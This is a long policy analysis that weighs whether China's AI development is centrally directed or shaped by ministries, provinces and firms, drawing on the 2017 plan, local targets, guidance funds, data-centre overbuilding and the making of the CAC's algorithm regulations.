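# Is China's AI development centrally planned or driven by local governments and firms?

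## The 2017 plan and the two ways of reading it

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan"). Its main aim was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is still the best-known statement of Chinese AI policy, and readers outside China have read it in two opposing ways. In the master-strategy reading, Beijing directs ministries, local governments and firms under one coherent plan. In the fragmented reading, Beijing sets goals, while ministries, local governments and firms compete and decide most of what happens.

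The State Council issues national plans, but it works under the Chinese Communist Party, whose leaders set the overall policy direction and appoint senior officials. Four agencies handle most AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning ministry and has power over investment funds and large projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) runs research programmes, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry, telecoms and software, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data. Provinces and cities have their own budgets and industrial policies. The firms that led Chinese AI in 2017, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, were private.

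### What the State Council asked for

The 2017 plan followed a three-year AI plan that four agencies issued in May 2016 under "Internet Plus", a programme for spreading internet technology through the economy. The earlier plan was meant to "cultivate new momentum for economic development" (*“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, CSET translation). In February 2017 the state added AI to its list of science "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding. Foreign events mattered too. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (Ding 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called this a "Sputnik moment".

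The State Council set its targets in three stages. The wording below follows the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | over RMB 150 billion | over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over RMB 400 billion | over RMB 5 trillion |
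| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the primary AI innovation centre | over RMB 1 trillion | over RMB 10 trillion |

Ding points out that these sums are gross output, though some English reports translated them as market size. Gross output includes an industry's sales to other industries as well as to final users, so it is larger than the industry's contribution to GDP. Ding used a market-research estimate of about RMB 15 billion for 2017 as his baseline. From there, the first target required tenfold growth in three years, or more than doubling every year, while the two later stages require only about 20 percent a year. The categories are also loosely defined. In the 2016 plan, the NDRC and its partners counted chips, basic software and computer vision as core AI, but put smart vehicles and robots in other categories.

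The plan follows its targets with a very long list of research and application tasks, then sets out how the work will be managed. The State Council put overall coordination under a "leading small group" on science and technology reform, one of the committees through which Xi Jinping exercises power. It placed an implementation office inside MOST and asked for annual assessments. Two of the plan's principles are in tension, so either reading can find support in the text. The plan promises to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". Directly afterwards, under the heading "Market-Dominant", it gives companies the main say over "the technological line" and assigns planning, policy support, regulation and similar tasks to government.

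### The case for a master strategy

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, contributed a good deal to the alarm in Washington. In November 2017 he told a think-tank audience that he had read the Chinese strategy and found it "pretty simple": China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), also records his complaint that the United States had no national strategy of its own. His summary overstated the State Council's text, which claimed a world-leading level for only "some technologies and applications" by 2025. He was more careful when a questioner pressed him, and guessed that in five years the two countries would possibly be level. A month after the speech, a commentary from the same think tank, CNAS's *China’s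 Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), repeated the exaggeration, saying China had announced that it would lead the world by 2025, five years ahead of the actual target.

Schmidt went on to chair the US National Security Commission on AI, whose final report in 2021 took seriously the possibility that China would overtake the United States within a decade. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) notes that the commissioners recommended "choke points" to hold back Chinese progress. This advice was consistent with the master-strategy reading but did not depend on it, since a shortage of advanced chips hurts Chinese developers whoever directs them. By then, a report for Congress had already described a consensus among analysts that China had a "unified, whole-of-government effort".

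U.S. officials have largely kept this vocabulary. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, named state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies as key drivers of Chinese progress in its 2024 report, according to SpaceNews. Its latest report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, has a chapter titled "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", which presents China as a single actor seeking control of everything from chips to trained models. Two days after that report came out, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report in which two committee chairmen called the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "a deliberate PRC strategy" backed by state policy and capital.

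A serious argument for central planning is that goals, money and political control in China all run through one Party. The Party's leadership and the State Council jointly back the 2017 plan. State banks, ministries and guidance funds (state-backed investment funds meant to draw private money into favoured industries) answer to officials whom the Party appoints. Ding found that the government was already experimenting with Party committees inside private companies and with "special management shares", small state holdings that carry a say in decisions. Xi has since reorganised decision-making within the Party to strengthen his own hold on the agenda, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. On this argument, rivalry between two mayors is little evidence of autonomy, because both want promotion from the same Party.

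### The case for a fragmented system

The rival account draws on "fragmented authoritarianism", a theory of Chinese politics that Kenneth Lieberthal, Michel Oksenberg and David Lampton developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. It holds that ministries and local governments bargain over policy made at the top and reshape it as they carry it out. According to the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, this system persists because market reforms since the late 1970s have given local governments the main responsibility for growth in their own territory, along with the freedom to pursue it. The centre therefore has to mobilise them with slogans loose enough for each to adapt. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng 2020) describes the 2017 plan as one of these, a "loose slogan rather than a concrete policy plan".

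Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, had made the first sustained case in March 2018. He organised it around four myths: that the 2017 plan was the starting point of Chinese AI planning, that China's approach is top-down and monolithic, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone there discusses AI ethics and safety. He countered the first by pointing out that companies and local governments had been making their own AI plans before July 2017. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) likewise wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that companies had invested heavily "well before the government set targets".

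Ding offered evidence of rivalry between ministries to counter the picture of a monolithic state. The 2016 Internet Plus plan gave four agencies, the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and CAC, the mandate to advance AI. A year later, the State Council put the implementation office under MOST and did not name the other three, which was striking because the document was otherwise so exhaustive. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted this as MOST staking a claim to high technology. MIIT then issued its own three-year action plan in December 2017, and DigiChina's *Translation* shows that it set concrete metrics to 2020. When the implementation office was formally established, 15 offices took part, this time including the NDRC by name.

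Ding wrote only of "some evidence" of infighting, and that caution is right. The State Council had told MOST to work "together with relevant departments", which left room for other ministries without naming them. The involvement of fifteen agencies could reflect a turf war or ordinary coordination, and the list alone doesn't show which. Precedent supports his case more strongly. When some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers drafted China's long-term science plan in the early 2000s, the quarrel over who would control the money grew so bitter that prominent Chinese scientists attacked the draft in a special issue of *Nature*.

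Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works*, published by MacroPolo in February 2018, shifts the focus from central ministries to mayors. Sheehan compares the AI plan with high-speed rail, the usual emblem of Chinese planning. In a decade, the central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track. Central officials designed the network, and state-owned enterprises built most of it. The AI plan also sets an ambitious national goal, but Sheehan argues that it works differently because private companies and, to a lesser extent, universities drive AI development.

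By Sheehan's count, the English version of the section on strategic objectives, the part that foreigners quote, has 530 words. The section on tasks has 6,704 and covers hundreds of items, including maritime robots, smart parcel sorting, brain-inspired chips and smart fisheries. Sheehan calls this a "wish list". A mayor who wants a promotion looks through it for something the city could plausibly deliver, then uses subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects to get local firms to deliver it. Nobody in Beijing needs to know in advance which city will do what. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste, and thought the method would be better at spreading proven technology than at producing scientific breakthroughs.

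The word count shows how diffuse the requests were, but not how much authority stood behind each one, and a short order may be more binding than a long list. The argument is weakest on promotion. Sheehan concedes that the Party's criteria for rating officials are not public, so he infers from the State Council's endorsement of AI that AI projects help an official's career. He also allows exceptions. Work on Chinese AI chips was "far more top-down", and so were the military directives and MOST's choice of a "national team" of firms, though he thought that title mostly recognised companies already in the lead. Chips and weapons are large exceptions, and a defender of the master-strategy reading could reply that they are the parts of AI that matter most to national power.

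The team that translated the plan had anticipated much of this, though its members differed in emphasis. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a DigiChina commentary from August 2017 (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot" because it had no single clear objective. He compared it to a Santa's list and thought that some passages were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy. But he also warned against dismissing it, since drafting such a document took political capital and considerable resources would follow. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the influence of MOST, a ministry in decline that had found in AI a way to stay relevant. Elsa Kania stressed the plan's strategic aims, including military ones, and saw it as a detailed agenda with significant funding.

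Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) falls between the two camps. Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, took the 2017 plan very seriously as a signal from the central government, but he focused on the response to it. In his account, ambitious local officials compete to turn their cities into showcases, and entrepreneurs hardened by years of copying and price wars fight over the opportunities. He accepted that much of the money would be wasted and thought the result could be worth it. The mechanism he describes is close to Sheehan's, but he gives more weight to the signal and the entrepreneurs. Lee also had a stake in the prospects of Chinese AI companies because he had invested in some of them.

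### How Western views have moved

The alarmed and sceptical readings have coexisted since 2017, often for different audiences, and throughout that time it has been hard to say which reading a given text supports. Zeng quotes a 2018 commentary by Jaqueline Ives and Anna Holzmann as an example of the top-down view, while Bartley cites the same piece as evidence of the freedom that local governments enjoy.

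Zeng gave the strongest version of the fragmented reading in 2020, when he called geopolitical factors "largely irrelevant" to what Chinese actors did. That is hard to reconcile with a speech he quotes, in which Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" in global technology competition. Later writers have mostly tried to combine the two readings. Bartley argues that fragmented authoritarianism described Chinese AI well until about 2022, when American export controls and disappointing local results led the Party to assert vertical control over chips, computing and AI. He says sectors driven by ordinary commerce stayed decentralised. Part of his evidence is the language on "overall coordination" in two ministry documents, but one of them dates from 2021, before the change he describes. In 2018 Sheehan described a fairly steady system of incentives, but *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer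 and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong.

By 2026 specialists were writing about the gap between their views and those of Congress. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, an article about brutal competition among Chinese AI firms, calls the 2030 goal "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing". Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that China had national programmes ranging from chips to applications, but that its policymakers were not aiming at artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives equal weight to "industry constraints" and "Beijing's policy focus" as forces on developers. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, prefers the term "managed pluralism".

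### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who sets the goals; who supplies the money, data and computing power; and who chooses the technical route or can stop a project under way.

The two camps disagree less about goals than they seem to. Both accept that the State Council announced the targets, although others helped to write them. MIIT, for example, called in 30 leading companies to work out the indicators for its own action plan. Schmidt's evidence was almost entirely about announced goals, and it shows what the leadership wanted.

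It is harder to say who would fund the plan. The State Council promised public funding but wrote of "the dominant role of the market in allocating resources", and it told officials to use existing funds and attract private capital. A target set in Beijing might therefore depend on a city's subsidy, a state-backed fund or a company's profits, and each funder has its own reasons to continue or withdraw.

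How far the state directs technical choices varies by field. The State Council generally left them to companies, and Sheehan's argument is strongest here. For chips, however, the state set detailed targets. In October 2017, MOST announced a project to develop processors for running neural networks by 2021, with twenty times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40 chip. Regulators can also block a company's plans without directing its technical choices, as they did when they halted the payments firm Ant Group's share offering in 2020. Engineers who choose their methods freely may therefore still face a veto, but that veto power does not amount to central planning.

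The text of the 2017 plan is good evidence of the government's priorities, which ministry drafted it, and the weaknesses officials would admit, such as China's lack of major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. It cannot show whether a province spent what it promised or whether a firm would have built the same product anyway. Triolo and Webster made the second point within weeks of the plan's publication, writing that private companies already had enough momentum to put China near the front in several uses of AI by 2030, and that the credit might not belong to any government plan. Meeting the output targets would not settle the question either, since officials could reach RMB 1 trillion partly by counting more of the economy as core AI.

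## What local plans, public money and data centres show

The 2017 plan called for a core AI industry worth RMB 150 billion by 2020. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Ding added up the targets that local governments had set for the same year and got RMB 429 billion, almost three times as much. If officials in Beijing had divided the national target among the provinces, the local targets should have added up to roughly RMB 150 billion. The gap suggests that each government chose its own target with little regard for the others. The targets are evidence of ambition and weak coordination but not of output, because a government can announce a target before any firm has opened.

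The exact ratio is uncertain. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh list the targets in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* and reach a similar total of RMB 432 billion. But only about half of China's 31 provinces (including cities such as Beijing and Shanghai) had set figures, and the total mixes three kinds of number.

| Basis of the 2020 figure | Provinces | RMB billion |
|---|---|---|
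| Stated for core AI | Guangdong, Sichuan, Anhui, Hunan, Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang, Guangxi | 142 |
| Calculated from another year's target | Beijing, Zhejiang, Chongqing, Hubei | 190 |
| Stated for "important AI industry", a different category | Shanghai | 100 |

The eight provinces in the first row came within RMB 8 billion of the national goal even without Beijing, Shanghai or Zhejiang, where Alibaba is based. So the overshoot is real, even if "almost three times" is too precise. Definitions also vary. Sichuan's core target is twice Beijing's in the same essay by Ding, but less than half of Beijing's in the table by Khanal and colleagues. By 2025 the pattern was also less uniform. Local targets for core AI totalled RMB 704 billion, against a national target of RMB 400 billion, but those for related industries fell slightly short of the national figure.

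Overbidding could plausibly fit the master-strategy reading while the bids exist only on paper, since a planner who expects many local projects to fail would welcome it. But it becomes an expensive way to plan once local governments start putting up buildings.

Some cities had AI policies before the national plan of July 2017, including Ding's two main cases, Hangzhou with its "AI Town" and Hefei with its "China Speech Valley". The plan then prompted others to follow, and by the end of 2018 more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies between them. The city of Beijing already had a cluster of AI firms when it became the country's first national pilot zone for AI in February 2019, a status that lets a city test policies with central approval. It did not publish its own version of the 2017 plan until May 2023, by which time it had nearly 30 percent of China's AI firms.

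### What the provinces took from the 2017 plan

Khanal and colleagues collected 580 AI policy documents that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022. They identified which provinces wrote long-term plans citing the 2017 plan, and coded the main texts for references to Xi Jinping, defence, national security, international competition and civil-military links. Most provinces adopted the 2017 plan's broad goal. By May 2023, 24 of the 31 had issued their own plans, and Guizhou and Jiangxi had done so within three months of the 2017 plan.

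The State Council and the provinces gave different reasons for developing AI. The State Council's plan mentions international competition or competitiveness 14 times, national security 8 times and defence 11 times. The provincial plans combined mention them 11, 4 and 14 times, and most of the references to defence come from provinces such as Shaanxi and Sichuan, which have large military industries to promote. When Anhui's officials wrote about competition, they meant competition with other Chinese provinces that had already published AI plans. Provincial governments also wrote far more about applications and enterprises than about basic theory, which the State Council had named as a national weakness. MacroPolo found the same emphasis on applications when it mapped local AI projects.

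Khanal and colleagues conclude that China's approach is not a coherent, well-coordinated national effort. Their word counts support this less strongly than they seem to. Provinces have no army or foreign policy, so even a tightly run national plan might leave security to the central government and growth to the provinces. The provinces' neglect of basic research is better evidence, because several of them have strong universities and could have worked on the gap that the State Council had pointed out.

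The study also examines why some provinces moved faster, by looking for combinations of conditions shared by provinces with the same outcome. It links speed to strong local firms and politically well-connected leaders, combined with weaker universities, and names four provinces that fit. But Anhui, one of the four, took 623 days by the study's own count, while Guizhou, which is not in the group, took 70. A more persuasive suggestion is that some provinces copied the central text quickly to show loyalty, while richer ones took longer and adapted it. Guangxi, a poor region on the Vietnamese border, is an exception because it moved quickly but rewrote the goal around its own geography, aiming to become a centre of AI innovation serving Southeast Asia.

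### Where the money went

Spending is better evidence than plans, and much of it is local. Ding reports that provincial and local governments accounted for 59 percent of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48 percent in 2007–2011. Guidance funds have been the most important channel for public money to reach AI companies. A government agency sets up the fund, announces a fundraising target, contributes part of the money and tries to raise the rest, typically 70 to 80 percent, from outside investors. Many of those investors are state-owned companies and banks.

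Government guidance funds hold much less money than their announced targets suggest. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) counted 1,741 funds in early 2020. Together the funds aimed to raise RMB 11 trillion and had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent. Some of the money raised was also idle. State auditors checked a sample of provincial venture funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. A Chinese research firm quoted in the study found that many regions with few AI companies had started AI funds anyway, so managers put money into projects that barely qualified.

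Foreign estimates have sometimes taken the headline sums at face value. Tianjin's $15 billion AI fund, for example, was often compared with American federal research spending. Ding cites a 2020 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses that disputed the comparison because Tianjin's figure did not appear to be annual, limited to research, or paid by the central government, and did not represent money actually spent.

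In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the money that did reach companies. They combined two investment databases with China's company registry and identified 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital. Most of the money went first into other funds, so they followed it through up to four layers of ownership until they could link over 90 percent of it to operating firms. They found that government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The AI category is broad because the team searched firms' registered business descriptions for keywords that included "big data" and "automation".

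AI made up 23 percent of the money that government funds invested and 21 percent of what private funds invested. The gap would probably be wider if the state had been pushing capital into AI against the market's judgement. But the shares may also be similar because private investors often invested after the government did. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both kinds of money, about 71 percent got the government's first. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. They seem to have treated an official choice as useful information.

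The two kinds of fund differ most in geography. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and are over-represented in poorer provinces relative to the number of AI firms there. Many government funds are required to invest locally. A central planner concerned only with the technological frontier would probably have concentrated the money in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou.

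Beraja and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that the returns on government funds' investments justify the cost. Firms backed by these funds had produced less software beforehand than privately backed firms. From this lower base, their output grew by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than that of privately backed firms, which still produced more in total. These findings are compatible with CSET's bleaker account because CSET's sources complain largely about capital that funds never raised, never invested or diverted elsewhere. A comparison of firms that received investment does not cover that money.

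In the RAND study *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, Chan, Smith and colleagues expect state support to speed up China's progress in AI, particularly through research, talent, subsidised computing and applications. But they attribute most of the growth to private firms and call the allocation of AI chips wasteful.

Results for the whole economy are less favourable, and may not apply to AI. ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital*, which uses twenty years of data from 280 Chinese cities, reports that government venture capital increased early-stage investment but appears to have discouraged people from starting firms overall. The paper suggests that it crowds out entrepreneurs in sectors the government does not favour. A study of AI firms alone would miss this effect because it occurs in other sectors.

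The funds multiplied partly because fiscal rules changed, as well as because officials were keen on technology. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the boom that began in 2014 to a reform of the national Budget Law, and CSET's team also notes that new restrictions on other local spending pushed governments towards guidance funds. Beijing had changed local behaviour through a fiscal rule that had nothing to do with AI.

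Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, see more deliberate design in the funds, which they describe as "financial statecraft", a way for the state to direct innovation. Recent figures give this view some support. Wency Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. But this total combines national funds with local investment vehicles and state-owned companies, so it shows that the state has displaced private investors, not that Beijing has displaced the provinces.

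The central government can steer local spending. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a national AI investment fund of RMB 60 billion requires provinces to contribute their own money. A province that wants central capital must spend its own money on a central priority, although it can still compete over which firms benefit.

### A test in concrete

When local officials rush to act on a signal from Beijing, they may be obeying orders or chasing growth and promotion, and the resulting industrial park looks the same either way. Central planning and local initiative would lead to different results only when the centre wants something that local officials do not, for example when it gives a project to another province or tells everyone to stop building. Data centres are such a case, because Beijing tried to decide where they should go.

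In 2022 the NDRC launched "East Data, West Computing", a scheme with eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Western provinces, which have cool weather and cheap power, were to take on work that could wait, while the east would keep tasks that need an instant response. American Affairs treats the scheme as the clearest case of central planning in Chinese AI, one that forces provinces to specialise instead of competing.

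Local governments competed anyway. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes how Shaanxi, which was not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks in the hope of becoming one later. Its officials built outside the central plan but still wanted central approval. Guizhou, which the scheme's supporters often cite as a success, has not made a profit on its data centres.

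The central government also encouraged the excess. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by MIIT and other agencies, called for expansion and set national metrics for 2023, 2024 and 2025. In December 2023 the NDRC endorsed computing vouchers, which local governments typically use to pay 30 to 60 percent of an AI firm's bill for renting computing power. Cities then outbid one another. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. The city of Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost of computing on Chinese-made hardware and 30 percent on foreign hardware, so its local subsidy supports the national aim of favouring Chinese hardware.

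By 2025 China had a glut of data centre capacity. A Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2025) found from procurement documents that state investment in computing centres had risen from about RMB 2.4 billion in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investors and local governments had assumed that state bodies would buy the capacity, but four industry sources put utilisation at only 20 to 30 percent. Officials or developers had cancelled over 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cited an estimate from MIT Technology Review that up to 80 percent of new capacity was unused. These usage figures are insiders' estimates and measure slightly different things, but falling rents also suggest a glut. According to TechSpot, the monthly rent for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips fell from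 a peak of around RMB 180,000 to 75,000.

The NDRC had begun to intervene by spring 2025. It started a national assessment, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. Developers of larger projects would have to show, among other things, that they had a buyer for the computing power.

In July Xi Jinping made the complaint public. He told a meeting on urban development that new projects were always "the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles", and asked whether all provinces should be building up these industries. The *People's Daily* put the question on its front page, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Xi would have had no reason to ask it if local officials had been carrying out an agreed division of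 labour. But few local politicians could miss the warning, and the NDRC had already acted before he gave it.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, turned the complaint into policy. It directs governments to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads this as a return of central authority over where capacity goes. The NDRC repeated the instruction to its officials on 30 July, according to 金融界's *国家发改委：深入实施“东数西算”工程 统筹布局、有序建设算力设施* (2026). But local governments were still competing to build a year after Xi's question. Three days before the NDRC repeated the instruction, Frank Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties were winning investment from major cities.

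### From idle servers to rising rents

By then rents were rising again. In the region around Beijing and Tianjin, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose by almost half, from RMB 65,000 in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, though it was still well below its earlier peak, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), an investor bulletin that cites brokers' research. The brokers put the growth of domestic demand at 417 percent and of supply at 128 percent. A Tencent manager told an industry conference in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. The rise in rents is harder to dismiss than these growth estimates, since both the brokers and the manager have an interest in talking up the sector.

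The old surplus has not disappeared, however. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes another executive at the same conference as saying that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." Training a large model takes a big cluster of matching chips, while running a finished model takes many small installations, ideally near its users. A half-empty data centre in the far west with a mixture of chips may suit neither use. Local governments had built a lot of capacity, but not enough of the kind that AI firms now need. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless describes China as having underinvested in data centres relative to the United States.

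Central officials have responded by trying to connect and manage existing computing capacity while building much more. In September 2026, more than four years after the launch of East Data, West Computing, MIIT announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) puts capacity for AI work in June at 2,185 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), up 177 percent in a year. The ministry plans to reach 9,800 by 2030, more than four times the June figure. Since it wants this growth, its dispute with local governments is over where and how they build.

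The shortage makes the test harder to interpret. Towns that compete for data centres while rents are rising may be ignoring Beijing, or they may have found paying customers. The cancellations of 2024 and 2025 are also weak evidence of obedience, because many of those projects were likely to lose money anyway. The rules on utilisation could provide clearer evidence. According to The Strategist, Beijing does not want new large data centres in cities where the existing ones run below 50 percent of capacity. If a city below that threshold gives up a profitable new data centre because of the rule, then Beijing has real control over the build-out, but if the city finds a way round the rule, local governments are still deciding where China's computing power goes.

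## How ministries and the Party make AI policy, and what changed after 2023

So far this report has used "Beijing" to mean several bodies that do not always agree. On data centres, for example, MIIT called for expansion and the NDRC later tried to restrain it. Whether China has a central plan for AI therefore depends partly on who in the capital makes the decisions, and officials do most of their bargaining in private.

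Despite the secrecy, researchers can study how regulations are made by working backwards from published documents. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls this "reverse engineering". He breaks a finished regulation into its terms and requirements and looks for the origin of each in state media, earlier rules and academic work. Differences between the draft and the final text, and between the agencies that signed each, suggest who wanted what. He also talks to people who advised on the drafting.

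The method can only find influences that left a trace, such as a magazine article. A phone call from a senior Party official usually leaves none, so the results may overstate the role of outsiders. Some steps are also guesswork. For instance, the final text of a regulation does not name the office that drafted it, so Sheehan sometimes infers the drafter from which office collected public comments.

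### From a news app to a national regulation

Sheehan's fullest example is China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which news stories, posts or products a user sees. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows it over five years, starting with Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that the company should not push values on its users and did not need an editor-in-chief. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for the stories the media featured, and Zhang was proposing to let software choose them. The *People's Daily* soon replied that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an era of algorithms. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation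 algorithms three days in a row.

Regulators punished ByteDance before any specific rule existed. The CAC's Beijing branch summoned managers of ByteDance's Toutiao app in December 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator, a separate agency, then permanently banned another ByteDance app.

The CAC knew how to control content but had little technical expertise. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. A think tank under MIIT led the committee, and technology companies joined its workshops. Its members drafted a self-discipline pledge for companies and technical requirements that became an official certification by 2020. In late 2019 the CAC issued a first set of rules, which dealt with recommendation algorithms only briefly.

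A year later the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on a long list of matters that needed regulation. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the main regulator of the subject. The CAC pushed its own concern up to the Party's leadership and then wrote the rules with the Party's endorsement, rather than carrying out a plan the leadership had given it.

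By then other people had their own reasons to regulate. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery apps set such tight deadlines that couriers ran red lights to meet them, and that some had died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 the State Council, followed by a group of seven agencies, told the platforms to ease the pressure, and the CAC's algorithm rules included protections for these workers. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the article led to these protections. Police were meanwhile detaining the leaders of couriers' strikes, so organised workers had no say in the regulation even though public anger could influence it.

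The CAC published its draft alone in August 2021. Three other agencies signed the final text on 31 December: MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces antitrust law. It included a new clause against using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the antitrust agency most likely asked for the clause when the CAC sought its signature.

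The regulation also created a registry in which companies had to file information about algorithms capable of influencing public opinion. One expert the CAC consulted had pointed to a similar directory in New York City. In 2023 officials began to use the registry almost as a licensing system, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. They did not formally change the registration process, so this new use was not visible in the regulations themselves.

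Companies influenced a second regulation, on AI-generated media. In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute called the term "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a phrase that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The CAC adopted the term in its January 2022 draft. It also adopted Tencent's broad definition, which covered far more than face-swapping, so the company may have helped bring more of its own products under regulation. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters.

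### Bargaining within limits

The theory of fragmented authoritarianism describes much of this well. The CAC needed other agencies to support and enforce its rules, and at least one seems to have obtained its own clause. But the theory mostly explains how ministries and provinces reshape a policy after leaders have set it. In this case, officials and outsiders did much of the policy work before the leadership had a policy.

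The bargaining did not extend to the Party's control of information, which was the regulation's original purpose and remained central to it. Sheehan describes Xi as setting the "direction of travel" and acting as the final backstop. State media often portray Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for the AI rules, which also lack the uncompromising character of policies he has taken over. He did intervene elsewhere, as when he decided to cancel Ant Group's share offering, so his absence from AI regulation may mean only that he had not yet chosen to step in.

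Sheehan suggests that debate was unusually open partly because AI was new, and ministries and state-owned companies had no long-established interests to defend. If so, debate should become less open as more money and power come to depend on AI.

The case is also better evidence about regulation than about industrial policy. Officials in Beijing can summon ByteDance's managers directly, but they need provinces and investors to build an industry. The central government may therefore have to bargain over a regulation's wording but be able to enforce it firmly once it is issued. It may struggle to control what happens after it announces an industrial plan, even though announcing one is easy.

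### Cycles and platforms

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has tried to explain why Chinese regulators leave technology companies alone for years and then crack down. The "dynamic pyramid model" in her book *High Wire* has three elements: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Because power is concentrated at the top, agencies follow the leadership, holding back while leaders want growth and rushing to act once leaders show displeasure. Policy therefore swings sharply, and the economic damage from a crackdown pushes leaders to relax controls again. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview about the book in The Strategist, she describes "repeated cycles of policy easing and tightening" and says regulators have gone easy on AI to help Chinese firms compete.

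The rules for chatbots went through such a cycle quickly. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that AI-generated content must be "true and accurate", a standard that no chatbot could meet. The final version in July was much less restrictive. Sheehan reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the CAC still blocked the wide release of chatbots for the first eight months of 2023 and then made companies wait months for approval. The CAC began to simplify the process in 2024. The government fully embraced AI companies only in early 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention.

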